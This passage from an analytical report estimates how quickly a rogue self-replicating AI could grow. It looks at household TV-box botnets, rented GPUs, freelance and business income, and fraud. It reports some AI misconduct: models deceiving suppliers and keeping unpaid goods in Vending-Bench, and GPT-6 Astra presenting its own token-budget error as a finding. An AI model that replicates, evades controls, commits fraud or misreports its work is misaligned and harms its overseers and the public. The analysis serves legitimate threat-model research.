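Critics disputed that small models were close to copying themselves at all. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the software project Rocky Linux, pointed out that Anthropic's own testing software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*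 (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register.

Kurtzer's point about instructions concerns whether an AI would choose to spread, not how fast it would grow once it started. Palisade's agents were also following instructions.

The missing login affects the estimate more. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge it and call their result an upper bound on success with real devices. The doubling time of days is based on how long it takes to install a model, so it leaves out the time needed to get past a login. If gaining access to suitable devices took as long as installation, the doubling time would be twice as long.

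The most serious problem is that the controlling model ran on a separate server, because it was too large for the imitation TV boxes it was spreading to. That model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the tests to complete the whole copying cycle. Smaller models could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Letting a small model query a stronger one made little difference, because the small model often failed to identify what help it needed.

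As of the October tests, the only model that could complete the cycle was too large to run on the devices. A population running entirely on TV boxes therefore had a demonstrated success rate of zero, and at that rate it wouldn't grow, however fast its members could install software. A population directed from a server could grow, but it would have the central point of control that the household version is supposed to avoid.

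Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. Small models have been gaining about 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If that continues, a model small enough for the boxes will match GLM-5.2's score by the end of 2026, though the researchers call this date a rough estimate. Such a model might not match GLM-5.2 at copying, since two models with equal scores can differ widely on a single task. Still, Claude's improvement over nine months in Palisade's results suggests that the gap could close quickly. Saxton quotes the researchers' summary of their position: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

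### Ordinary losses and the precedent of Mirai

Household devices also drop out of a botnet without any effort to remove the infection, because people unplug them, restart them or throw them away. 爱范儿 cites a study of internet customers with infected devices in which 74 percent of infections disappeared within 14 days even when the provider sent no warning. The figure was 92 percent when the provider sent a warning and restricted the connection, so only the 74 percent looks like ordinary loss.

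Losing 74 percent of devices in 14 days is a continuous loss rate of about 0.096 a day. A population that would otherwise double every three days grows at a rate of 0.231 a day. Subtracting the losses leaves 0.135, which gives a doubling time of about five days. At the slow end of the earlier range, the doubling time would rise from four days to nine. Any population that needed more than about a week to double before losses would shrink, including one that had to spend weeks setting up its boxes one by one.

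A model split across many boxes is more fragile than the same number of boxes working separately, because losing one can stop the whole copy. At the same rate of loss, a copy using 15 boxes would lose one about every 17 hours, and would stop working each time unless it kept spares or quickly found a replacement. The infections in that study were not AI models, and an AI might hold on to its devices better than ordinary malware does.

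Ordinary malicious software can spread through household devices much faster than Anthropic's estimate. Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, took over cameras, routers and similar equipment. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., USENIX Security 2017) reports that it initially doubled in size every 75 minutes. It infected nearly 65,000 devices within 20 hours, about as many as 16 doublings from a single device would produce.

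Early on, Mirai therefore doubled some 25 to 75 times as fast as an AI would at the 1.3 to 4 days per doubling calculated above. Mirai's program was small and followed fixed instructions, so it did not have to transfer gigabytes of weights or spend a day or more working out how to run a model on each new device.

But Mirai's fast growth did not last long. Another 20 hours at the same pace would have brought it to more than four billion devices. Instead it levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000, and later peaked at around 600,000. A program with a fixed set of attacks can infect only the devices on which those attacks work. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI to be able to work out how to infect unfamiliar devices, so it might have more devices to infect and could keep growing for longer than Mirai did, though far more slowly.

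## Rented computers: price, size and supply

An AI that rents space in a data centre gets far more computing power than a botnet of television boxes could give it, but it has to pay by the hour. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, reduced the matter to one price. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, what matters is whether an AI can keep earning $1 an hour by itself. Once it can, the number of copies grows more or less exponentially, though Segerie expected it to level off eventually. (Strictly, an AI that earned exactly $1 an hour would only break even.)

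Renting an H100 in late 2026 costs closer to $3 an hour than $1. Small renters can't always find one, and the largest models need well over a hundred at once.

### What an hour costs in late 2026

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. Among Nvidia's newer chips, the H200 was $6.88, the B200 $9.52 and the B300 $10.85.

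The baseline calculation assumed that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour. At $2.95, running a copy on one H100 costs about $71 a day instead of $48, so the slow rented case, in which a copy earns $60 a day, loses money. In the fast case, a copy earns $480 a day, still far more than it costs to run, but the doubling time rises from 5.8 days to 6.9.

The price of renting an H100 varies widely by provider. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a range from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour per H100, in blocks of eight that the customer pays for in advance. Advertised prices are also higher than what renters actually pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median of 36 listings in mid-October was $3.53, about 29 percent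 above an index based on transactions.

The price has also been unsteady. H100s rented for $8 an hour in 2023, but by October 2024 seven resale markets offered them for under $2 (Cheah, 2024, *$2 H100s*). *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling as better chips arrived, but demand for AI agents and for image and video generation had used up the spare chips. In September the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22 percent in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). That month's rise added $14 a day to the cost of a copy, more than the $12 margin in the slow rented case.

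Prices for newer chips rose even faster. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median advertised price of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price of chips from the H100's generation rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

The shortage may now be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX cut its rental price for Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic returned chips. But a few weeks of falling rents haven't undone the earlier rise. The data firm Silicon Data found short-term B200 rents 28 percent higher in November than in May, according to TMTPost's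 *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. A forecaster in December 2026 could reasonably use any price from $2 to $3.50 an hour for an H100.

### How much a small renter can get

No good public count exists of the GPUs open to small renters, but they are clearly a small part of the market. SemiAnalysis explains that most rental business is done under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. AI companies rent the largest blocks, tens of thousands of chips at a time, for four or five years. The GPUs that anyone can rent by the hour are often whatever is left over, although a few providers specialise in hourly rental.

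SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in the spring of 2026. When its analysts looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had none, and some of the largest had stopped renting out single servers.

Providers tend to keep their advertised on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so in a shortage the machines run out before the price changes. An estimate that assumes unlimited supply at a listed price of $2 could therefore be badly wrong even though the price is accurate.

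Marketplace listings give some idea of how many chips are available to rent. On 14 November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* counted 29 offers across two versions of the RTX PRO 6000, a 96-gigabyte chip that typically rents for about $1.40 an hour. If every offer covered eight chips, which is probably an overestimate, that would make 232 chips. This count leaves out other providers and other chips, so it covers only a small part of the market.

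A population that started as one copy on one GPU would need 64 GPUs after six doublings, or about five weeks in the fast rented case. SemiAnalysis had trouble filling an order of that size. Beyond that point, growth would depend at least as much on how many GPUs were available as on how much the copies earned.

An AI could instead look for longer contracts, which cover most of the chips, but these raise the start-up cost. SemiAnalysis reports customers agreeing to pay more than 20 percent in advance on some multi-year deals. Twenty percent of a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour is about $4,100 per GPU, or five times the two weeks' rent that the baseline calculation assumes. In the fast case, that would lengthen the doubling time from about 6 days to about 14. The AI would also owe the rest of the year's rent even if it ran out of work.

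Supply for small renters seems to have improved since the spring. SemiAnalysis had already heard of customers splitting their clusters and subletting the pieces. By December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI companies that had apparently committed to more machines than they could use.

### Why a large model needs 160 GPUs

A model has to fit in GPU memory while it runs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and data centres usually install H100s in boxes of eight, with 640 gigabytes in total. At one byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 30 gigabytes and fits on one H100. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes, so it needs at least 16 boxes, plus memory for the text it is working on. An AI would have to rent all of these boxes before it could use the model, because part of a model does no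 useful work.

Several commenters on Segerie's post tried to work out whether a rogue AI could run such a model on ordinary rented machines. The big AI companies connect their chips with very fast networks, but someone who rents machines from scattered sources might have a link of only 1 gigabyte a second between them.

One participant split a 10-trillion-parameter model over 20 boxes, or 160 H100s. A model consists of layers that work in sequence, so each box can hold a twentieth of the layers and pass its result to the next, like stations on an assembly line. For each token, the result in this example is a list of 32,768 numbers. At one byte each, that makes about 32 kilobytes, and so the link can carry at most

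1 GB per second / 32 kB per token ≈ 30,000 tokens per second

Real connections rarely run at their limit, so the participant halved the figure to 15,000.

The next step was to check that the chips could keep up. The example used a "mixture of experts" model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, in this case a quarter. Each active parameter requires about two arithmetic operations. A box therefore has to perform

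2 × 10 trillion / (4 × 20) = 250 billion operations per token

At 15,000 tokens a second, eight H100s would perform 3.75 quadrillion operations a second, 20 to 25 percent of their capacity. The chips would spend most of their time waiting for the network, but the arrangement would work. The estimate's author called the link borderline and the numbers hasty. If the model activated a smaller share of its parameters, the chips could process more tokens a second, so the link would limit them even more. With a faster link, the chips still couldn't process much more than 60,000 tokens a second, even if they were never idle.

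The discussion covered speed but not cost, which can be calculated from the rental price. At $2 an hour each, 160 GPUs cost $320 an hour. If one copy uses 50 tokens a second, 15,000 tokens a second will serve 300 copies at about $1.07 an hour each, close to Segerie's $1. At the November price of $2.95 per GPU, the cluster costs $472 an hour and each copy about $1.57. If the link ran at its full 30,000 tokens a second, the cost per copy would halve.

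The figure of 50 tokens a second measures an amount of work, since no single copy would run that fast on this cluster. A copy writes its tokens one after another, and every token passes through all 20 boxes. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading just the quarter of the model that one token uses takes about a tenth of a second in total. That limits a copy to roughly 11 tokens a second unless the AI finds a way to produce several at a time. The cluster would reach 15,000 tokens a second by running well over a thousand of these slow copies side by side. The cost per token stays the same, but each job takes longer, which delays payment.

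### The threshold for starting

A struggling AI may be able to afford about $1 an hour per copy, but the cost is that low only when all 300 copies have work. The cluster rents for $320 an hour whether or not it is busy, so with work for only 30 copies, each has to earn $10.67 an hour to break even.

Smaller models have much lower thresholds. The figures below use the November price of $2.95 and, except for the largest model, the fewest H100s or full boxes that can hold the weights at one byte per parameter.

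| Model size | H100s | Rent per hour | Two weeks' rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 1 | $2.95 | $990 |
| 122 billion (the Qwen model in Palisade's tests) | 2 | $5.90 | $1,980 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | $47.20 | $15,900 |
| 10 trillion | 160 | $472 | $158,600 |

An AI with $5,000 could run the smallest of these models for 70 days and the largest for less than 11 hours. If clients took two weeks to pay, an AI that depended on the largest model would run out of money long before its first income and never start to grow. The one-line growth equation does not include this possibility because it is written as if a hundredth of the money could buy a hundredth of a copy.

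Newer chips don't lower the threshold much. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 40 of them could hold the 10-trillion-parameter model, but at $10.85 an hour each, they would cost $434 an hour. Compressing the model would lower it more. Another participant in the 2024 discussion thought that a very large model stored at half a byte per parameter might fit in 8 to 12 boxes, which would cut the rent by 40 to 60 percent but might reduce the model's quality.

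A population could also start with a small model and save up for a large one. The time needed would depend almost entirely on its margin. A hundred copies with a margin of $12 a day each would need 132 days to save two weeks' rent on 160 H100s, and they couldn't spend anything on adding copies in the meantime. If each copy earned $480 a day, as in the fast case, they would need four days.

The threshold matters less as the population grows. Renting a second cluster doubles the number of copies in one step, but renting an eleventh adds only a tenth, so by then the smooth equation is a good approximation again.

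Small models are also cheaper per copy. An H100 can produce 1,300 tokens a second with a 26-billion-parameter model, the speed used earlier to check the estimate for the television boxes. That is enough to serve 26 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Each copy costs about 11 cents an hour, a fourteenth as much as a copy of the giant model. The baseline assumes one copy per GPU, which is pessimistic for an AI like this.

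A small model may not be able to do anything people will pay for, but small models are becoming more capable. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If large models shrank at the same rate, an ability that needs 160 GPUs today would need 16 a year from now. But Puri measured this at fairly modest scores, and warns that developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks without making them much more useful.

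### Whether anyone could cut off the supply

People in the 2024 discussion disagreed about how easily governments and companies could keep a rogue AI from renting chips. One participant thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. A large population of AIs would also be easier to find than a small one because it used so many machines. Another commenter said that an AI spending large sums would attract attention from the police and society in general.

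Others doubted that anyone could close the market completely. Many GPUs are spread around the world, and nobody tracks them. Shutting out every illegitimate buyer would mean controlling who can buy or rent a box of eight H100s anywhere, and a country that wanted to attract AI business might decline to take part. One person said they had rented three such boxes the week before.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the second is mainly about survival. The participant who defended it at greatest length agreed that the world could deny rogue AIs most of the supply, and expected rogue AIs to be worse off as manufacturers became more careful with newer chips. This participant did not claim that rogue AIs could obtain even 5 percent of all GPUs. A population of rogue AIs might therefore be very hard to eliminate but still stop growing at a modest size. Three boxes contain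 24 GPUs, which is plenty for a small model but less than a sixth of the 160-GPU cluster.

Parekh describes new US limits in 2026 on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, which show that governments try to control who rents computing power as well as who buys chips. But Parekh also expects the limits to leave more chips for customers in the United States, at least for a while. A rogue AI that could pass for an American start-up might then find it easier to rent computing power.

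Even with no deliberate restrictions, ordinary scarcity kept small renters out of much of the H100 market in the spring of 2026.

### Falling prices and who benefits from them

The rent on an H100 rose during 2026, but the cost of getting a given result from AI can still fall, because newer models do the same work with less computation. Puri notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matches GPT-4 on many benchmarks at roughly a fifteenth of GPT-4's price in early 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year, a little faster than the tenfold yearly fall in model size. The cost would then halve about 3.7 times a year, so a fixed budget would buy twice as much roughly every 3.2 months.

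This saving can't simply be added to the growth rate, because the AI's competitors get it too. A rogue AI that earned a steady $1,000 a day and spent it all on computing power could run 13 times as many equally capable copies after a year, without reinvesting any profit. But its income would stay steady only if clients kept paying the old price for the work.

In the slow rented case, a copy earns $60 a day and costs $48. After 3.2 months, the same work costs $24, and the start-up cost of the next copy has fallen from $672 to $336. If the pay stays at $60, the margin triples to $36 and the population's doubling time falls from 48 days to 13. But rival sellers can now also do the job for $24, and so can the client, who may decide not to hire anyone. If competition halves the pay as well, to $30, the margin is $6. Each copy then saves half as much towards the halved start-up cost, so the population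 still doubles every 48 days.

If pay falls 13-fold over a year, or about 0.7 percent a day, the population's revenue grows about 0.7 percentage points a day more slowly than its number of copies. In the slow rented case, revenue would double in about 92 days instead of 48. If the number of copies grew by less than 0.7 percent a day, monthly revenue would fall even as the population grew.

How closely pay follows cost depends on the kind of work. A rogue AI gets the full saving only if it keeps replacing its model, because much of the fall in cost comes from newer models that need less computing power for the same work. An AI that kept copying its original weights would benefit only from better software and cheaper chips, while its competitors switched to better models.

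## Paid work: whether an agent earns more than it costs

An AI that rents an H100 at late-2026 prices has to earn $2 to $3.50 an hour from it to break even. Online freelancers charge several times that much, so an agent that did the same work at the same price could spend most of its income on new copies. But agents still fail at most freelance jobs, and they have to pay for their computing power whether or not the client pays them.

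### The optimistic calculation

The simplest case for a large margin is in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. If a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run can do a human knowledge worker's job, it could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. The article uses this to explain why companies might invest trillions of dollars in chips, but a rogue AI with the same margin could multiply very quickly.

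A copy that worked around the clock at $20 an hour would earn $480 a day. In the baseline calculation, this is the fast rented case, and the population doubles every 5.8 days. At $200 an hour, the population would double every 2.9 days, or every 3.2 days at the November rent of $2.95. Ten times the pay only halves the doubling time because of the two-week income delay.

80,000 Hours asks what would follow if an AI could do such a job, without predicting whether or when one will. The calculation also assumes that the AI always has customers, but a single copy earning $20 an hour needs only 2.4 hours of paid work a day to cover a rent of $2 an hour. With eight paid hours a day, the population would still double in about 10.5 days.

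Finding customers for a growing population of copies is harder. After ten doublings, or about two months in the fast case, 1,024 copies would need nearly 25,000 hours of paid work a day, as much as 3,000 full-time workers do. Thousands of clients would have to trust a seller with no history and keep paying the same price even as the supply of work grew.

AI companies are a useful comparison, since they have the best models and plenty of willing customers. 80,000 Hours estimates that their computing power grows threefold to fourfold a year and their revenue fourfold to fivefold, so both double roughly every five to eight months. These companies spend heavily on training new models, which a rogue AI could skip. But investors pay for much of their expansion, whereas a rogue AI would have only its own earnings.

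### How many freelance jobs agents can complete

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from 2025, measures how often agents can do real freelance work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files, the professional's finished work, the price and the hours it took.

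An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as a success if a majority think a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that succeed.

The average project cost $632.60 and took the professional 28.9 hours, which is about $22 an hour. The median price was $200 and the median time 11.5 hours. The lower of 80,000 Hours' two figures is therefore close to what freelancers earn, at least on these projects.

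When the benchmark came out, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Nearly half of the failures involved amateur-quality work, and more than a third involved missing or unfinished parts, such as videos that ended too early.

Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Scale Labs' leaderboard later listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent. In November, Anthropic published the highest score so far, 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The best score has doubled about every three months. It can double only once more, because the maximum is 100 percent.

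The test leaves out some of the difficulty of freelancing. The projects exclude work that involves dealing directly with a client, and the agent never has to find a customer, agree on a price or collect the money. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A high score would not mean that an agent could do a whole job.

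The research group Epoch AI tested models on messier work by giving them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). This still counts as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

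In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any of the tasks in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models did reach the level of a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. A rogue AI would be selling contract work, so it might find paying clients well before it could replace a permanent employee.

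### Why a success rate is not a profit

Suppose an agent spends s dollars on each attempt at a job that pays P dollars, and succeeds with probability p. On average, each attempt brings in

pP − s

so the agent breaks even when p = s/P. A rise in p helps only if s doesn't rise even faster.

The Remote Labor Index gives rough values for all three. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety let the agents spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. At the average price of $632.60, an agent that spends $50 per attempt needs a success rate of 7.9 percent to break even, and one that spends $150 needs 23.7 percent.

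The table below assumes that each agent spends its full allowance and that clients pay the average price 14 days later. The doubling time follows from the return per dollar and this 14-day delay, if the agent spends all its income on further jobs. For Fable 5.2, the $150 is an assumption carried over from Fable 5.

| Model | Success rate | Average income per attempt | Spending per attempt | Return per dollar | Doubling time |
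|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 | $0.79 | Shrinks |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 | $1.05 | About 185 days |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | $0.67 | Shrinks |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $150 | $1.74 | About 17 days |

On these assumptions, Opus 4.8 makes a profit of about $3 per attempt, while Fable 5 loses $50 even though it succeeded almost twice as often.

Agents spent less than the table assumes, because the Center for AI Safety set the spending limits high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects. Fable 5 would have broken even at about $100 per attempt. Fable 5.2 is also cheaper per token than earlier Fable models, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026)). If Fable 5.2 spent $100 per attempt instead of $150, the doubling time would fall from 17 days to 10.

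The price of the job matters just as much. A few expensive projects raise the average price. At the median price of $200, Fable 5.2 would take in only $83 per attempt, so it would lose money if it spent $100 on each one.

An agent could respond by bidding only for large jobs. This might work, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly. The agent could also specialise in the few kinds of work where early successes were concentrated, including sound effects, logos and written reports. However, a thousand copies would have less choice of jobs than one agent, because they would soon have to compete for the best ones or accept worse ones.

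An agent would also benefit from knowing which of its work is good enough to deliver, but agents are poor at judging this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the finished files and decided whether a client would accept them. The judge approved 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted 8.33 percent. If an agent had used this judge to decide what to send, more than half of the projects it sent would have been substandard. On a marketplace where clients leave reviews, that would soon make it harder to find work.

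Even benchmarks that report results in dollars tend to leave out part of the cost. Scale Labs reports "Dollars Earned", the total price of the projects an agent completed successfully, without subtracting what the agent spent. Its other financial measure, "Cost Savings", counts a failed project as zero savings for the client. This makes sense for a client who can fall back on a human, but an agent working at its own expense loses up to $150 when it fails.

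Some tasks pay less than an expensive model costs to run, even if the model always succeeds. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. A rogue AI running an open-weight model on a rented GPU would pay less per attempt, though it would probably fail more often.

Qu and colleagues cite an anecdote from a LinkedIn post about work at the low-paid end of the market. An AI agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, or about $29 a day, which is too little to rent an H100 full time.

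But writing 2,000 posts would take far less than a week of computing. If each post took 1,500 tokens, a small model producing 1,300 tokens a second could write them all in under 40 minutes, for about $2 of rent. The profit margin could be very large, at least on the writing itself. The number of readers limits this business, since a hundred such agents would have to find a hundred times as many readers or share the same ones. One person's account of one good week is also weak evidence about the next week.

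### Agents that run shops and businesses

Running a business tests some of what the Remote Labor Index leaves out, including finding customers and managing money over a long period. The company Andon Labs tests AI agents this way, using both simulated and real businesses.

In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and handle refunds, and some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt. GPT-6 Astra ranks first, with an average final balance of $15,515.

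The balance grew 31-fold, equivalent to doubling every 74 days. The agent could not sustain that pace, because one machine in one place can sell only so many snacks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, but even that would mean doubling only every 52 days on average.

GPT-6 Astra makes a profit of about $41 per simulated day from its vending machine. An H100 at $2 an hour costs $48 a day, so an agent that rented one full-time would lose money. To make a profit, it would have to manage several vending machines at once or rent the GPU only when it had decisions to make. Both seem feasible, since a vending machine does not need constant attention.

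These balances probably overstate what an agent could earn lawfully. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which ranked second behind GPT-6 Astra, kept goods it had not paid for.

Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Remote Labor Index but came only twelfth in this simulation, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It placed small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. It also recognised the test and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of a trap, so its score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

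AI agents have done worse running real shops. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of small shops in offices. Futurism describes a kiosk at a newspaper, where one agent ran the shop and a second acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

A physical shop also needs people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines that agents ran at the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. The agents decided what to stock and what to charge, but they needed someone to fill the machines, which Andon Labs could do for a fee. This labor cost rises with the number of shops, even if the AI becomes cheaper.

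An online business avoids most of this. In a trial that began on 30 November 2026, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece (Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments. Humans were not allowed to help, and the agents could not send unsolicited offers. They had to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

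In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 per business, but it made no sales and lost less mainly because it spent so little. The more active businesses found few customers. Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503.

Few human businesses would make a profit in their first three days either, and some of the advertising might have paid off later. But the early losses matter for a growth estimate even if the business eventually succeeds, because money spent on finding the first customers adds to the start-up cost, which in the baseline is only two weeks' rent. If each new copy had to spend another $500 on advertising, the start-up cost would rise from $672 to $1,172, and the doubling time would rise from 5.8 days to 7.2 in the fast rented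 case and from 48 days to 77 in the slow one.

Copies could avoid this cost by sharing one business and one reputation, but then they would all depend on how much that business could sell.

### Competition and the margin

Even if an agent can do paid work at a profit today, competition may remove most of that profit. Anyone can rent the same model, or download it if it is open-weight, and offer the same work. If a job costs $2 to do and clients pay $20 for it, another seller can offer $15, and a third $10. Sellers have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the running cost, which leaves almost nothing to spend on new copies of the agent.

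The economist Robin Hanson made a general version of this argument in the 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", which is about uploads, or software copies of human minds. If another worker costs only as much as the hardware to run it, the number of workers can grow until wages fall to about the cost of that hardware. Wages would fall even if many uploads preferred not to copy themselves, because the willing ones could make as many copies as the market would support. A rogue AI that multiplied quickly would lower its own pay in the same way, even without rivals.

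Clients can also use the model themselves. Once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on most first tries, Epoch AI partly automated that step in its own work without hiring an AI freelancer (Hong and colleagues). An agent that sold only what its clients could get from their own subscriptions would lose them just as its work became good enough to sell.

Competition lowered earnings in a small experiment in the vending simulation. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran machines at the same location, they ended the year with an average balance of about $8,850, 22 percent less than the $11,400 they averaged when each ran alone (Andon Labs). The three still made a profit, but with three hundred agents competing, there might have been little profit left.

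The margin can also disappear because costs rise. If a chip that rents for $2 an hour could bring in $20, companies would bid up the rent. Clients might go on paying $20, but most of the money would go to the chips' owners. Demand for AI agents already helped push up GPU rents in early 2026. A rogue AI that had seized its machines would pay no rent, so it could make a profit at prices that drove renters out of business.

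80,000 Hours expects something similar in the long run. The same article starts with $20 to $200 an hour but later describes billions of AI workers available for tens of cents an hour. It also suggests that without robots, an additional chip would eventually earn less than it cost to produce, because software alone would have too little useful work to do. The $20 to $200 range therefore describes an early period when AI labour is still scarce.

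The usual reply is that this period could last long enough to matter. Human wages fall slowly, and clients are used to paying human prices. Many of them don't know what a model can do, or would rather pay someone else to use it. An early seller could charge slightly less than a human and keep a large margin until others caught up. AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than their computing power, so competition has not yet driven down what they earn per chip. But they sell the newest models, while a rogue AI with an open-weight model would be selling something many others also had.

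The freelance market has not collapsed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to push down wages mainly where clients can break work into standard digital tasks, especially in junior and mid-level programming. Prices should fall later for projects that depend on long-term design or close cooperation with people, but agents are also worse at those projects.

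How much the delay helps depends on the original margin. Suppose pay halves every 100 days while the cost of running a copy stays at $48 a day. A copy that starts at $480 a day still earns $240 a day after 100 days, and the population's doubling time has risen only from 5.8 days to 8.1. If every copy can find work, the population has by then doubled at least 12 times, from one copy to more than 4,000. Those copies would need nearly 100,000 hours of paid work a day, so the population might run out of clients before competition removed its margin.

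A copy that starts at $60 a day reaches break-even after 32 days. Even if pay had stayed the same, the population of copies would have needed 48 days to double.

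## Fraud and theft as sources of income

A rogue AI that could not find paying clients might turn to crime. Nobody has observed what such an AI would earn, but one way to estimate it is to start from what human criminals take. This market-share method takes the yearly revenue from some kind of crime, assumes that the AI captures a percentage of it, and divides by what a copy costs to run for a year:

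number of copies = share × total revenue / yearly cost of a copy

At the baseline price of $2 an hour, a copy that uses one H100 costs $17,520 a year.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the official US total. Victims reported losing $20.877 billion in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up $17.7 billion of this. One percent of the fraud losses is $177 million, which would pay for

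$177,000,000 / $2 = 88.5 million GPU-hours

That is enough to run about 10,100 GPUs all year. At the November rental price of $2.95, it would run about 6,850.

### How far the totals differ

The FBI's figure covers mainly American victims who filed a complaint. Estimates of the worldwide total vary enormously.

Chainalysis, a firm that analyses the public record of cryptocurrency payments, found that criminal and sanctioned addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, up from $57.2 billion in 2024 (Torpey, *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*). About two-thirds of the 2025 total went to organisations and countries under sanctions (AMBCrypto, *Sanctioned entities moved $104B through crypto in 2025*), leaving roughly $50 billion for everything else. Scams took $17 billion (Garcia, 2026, *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*) and thefts a little over $3.4 billion.

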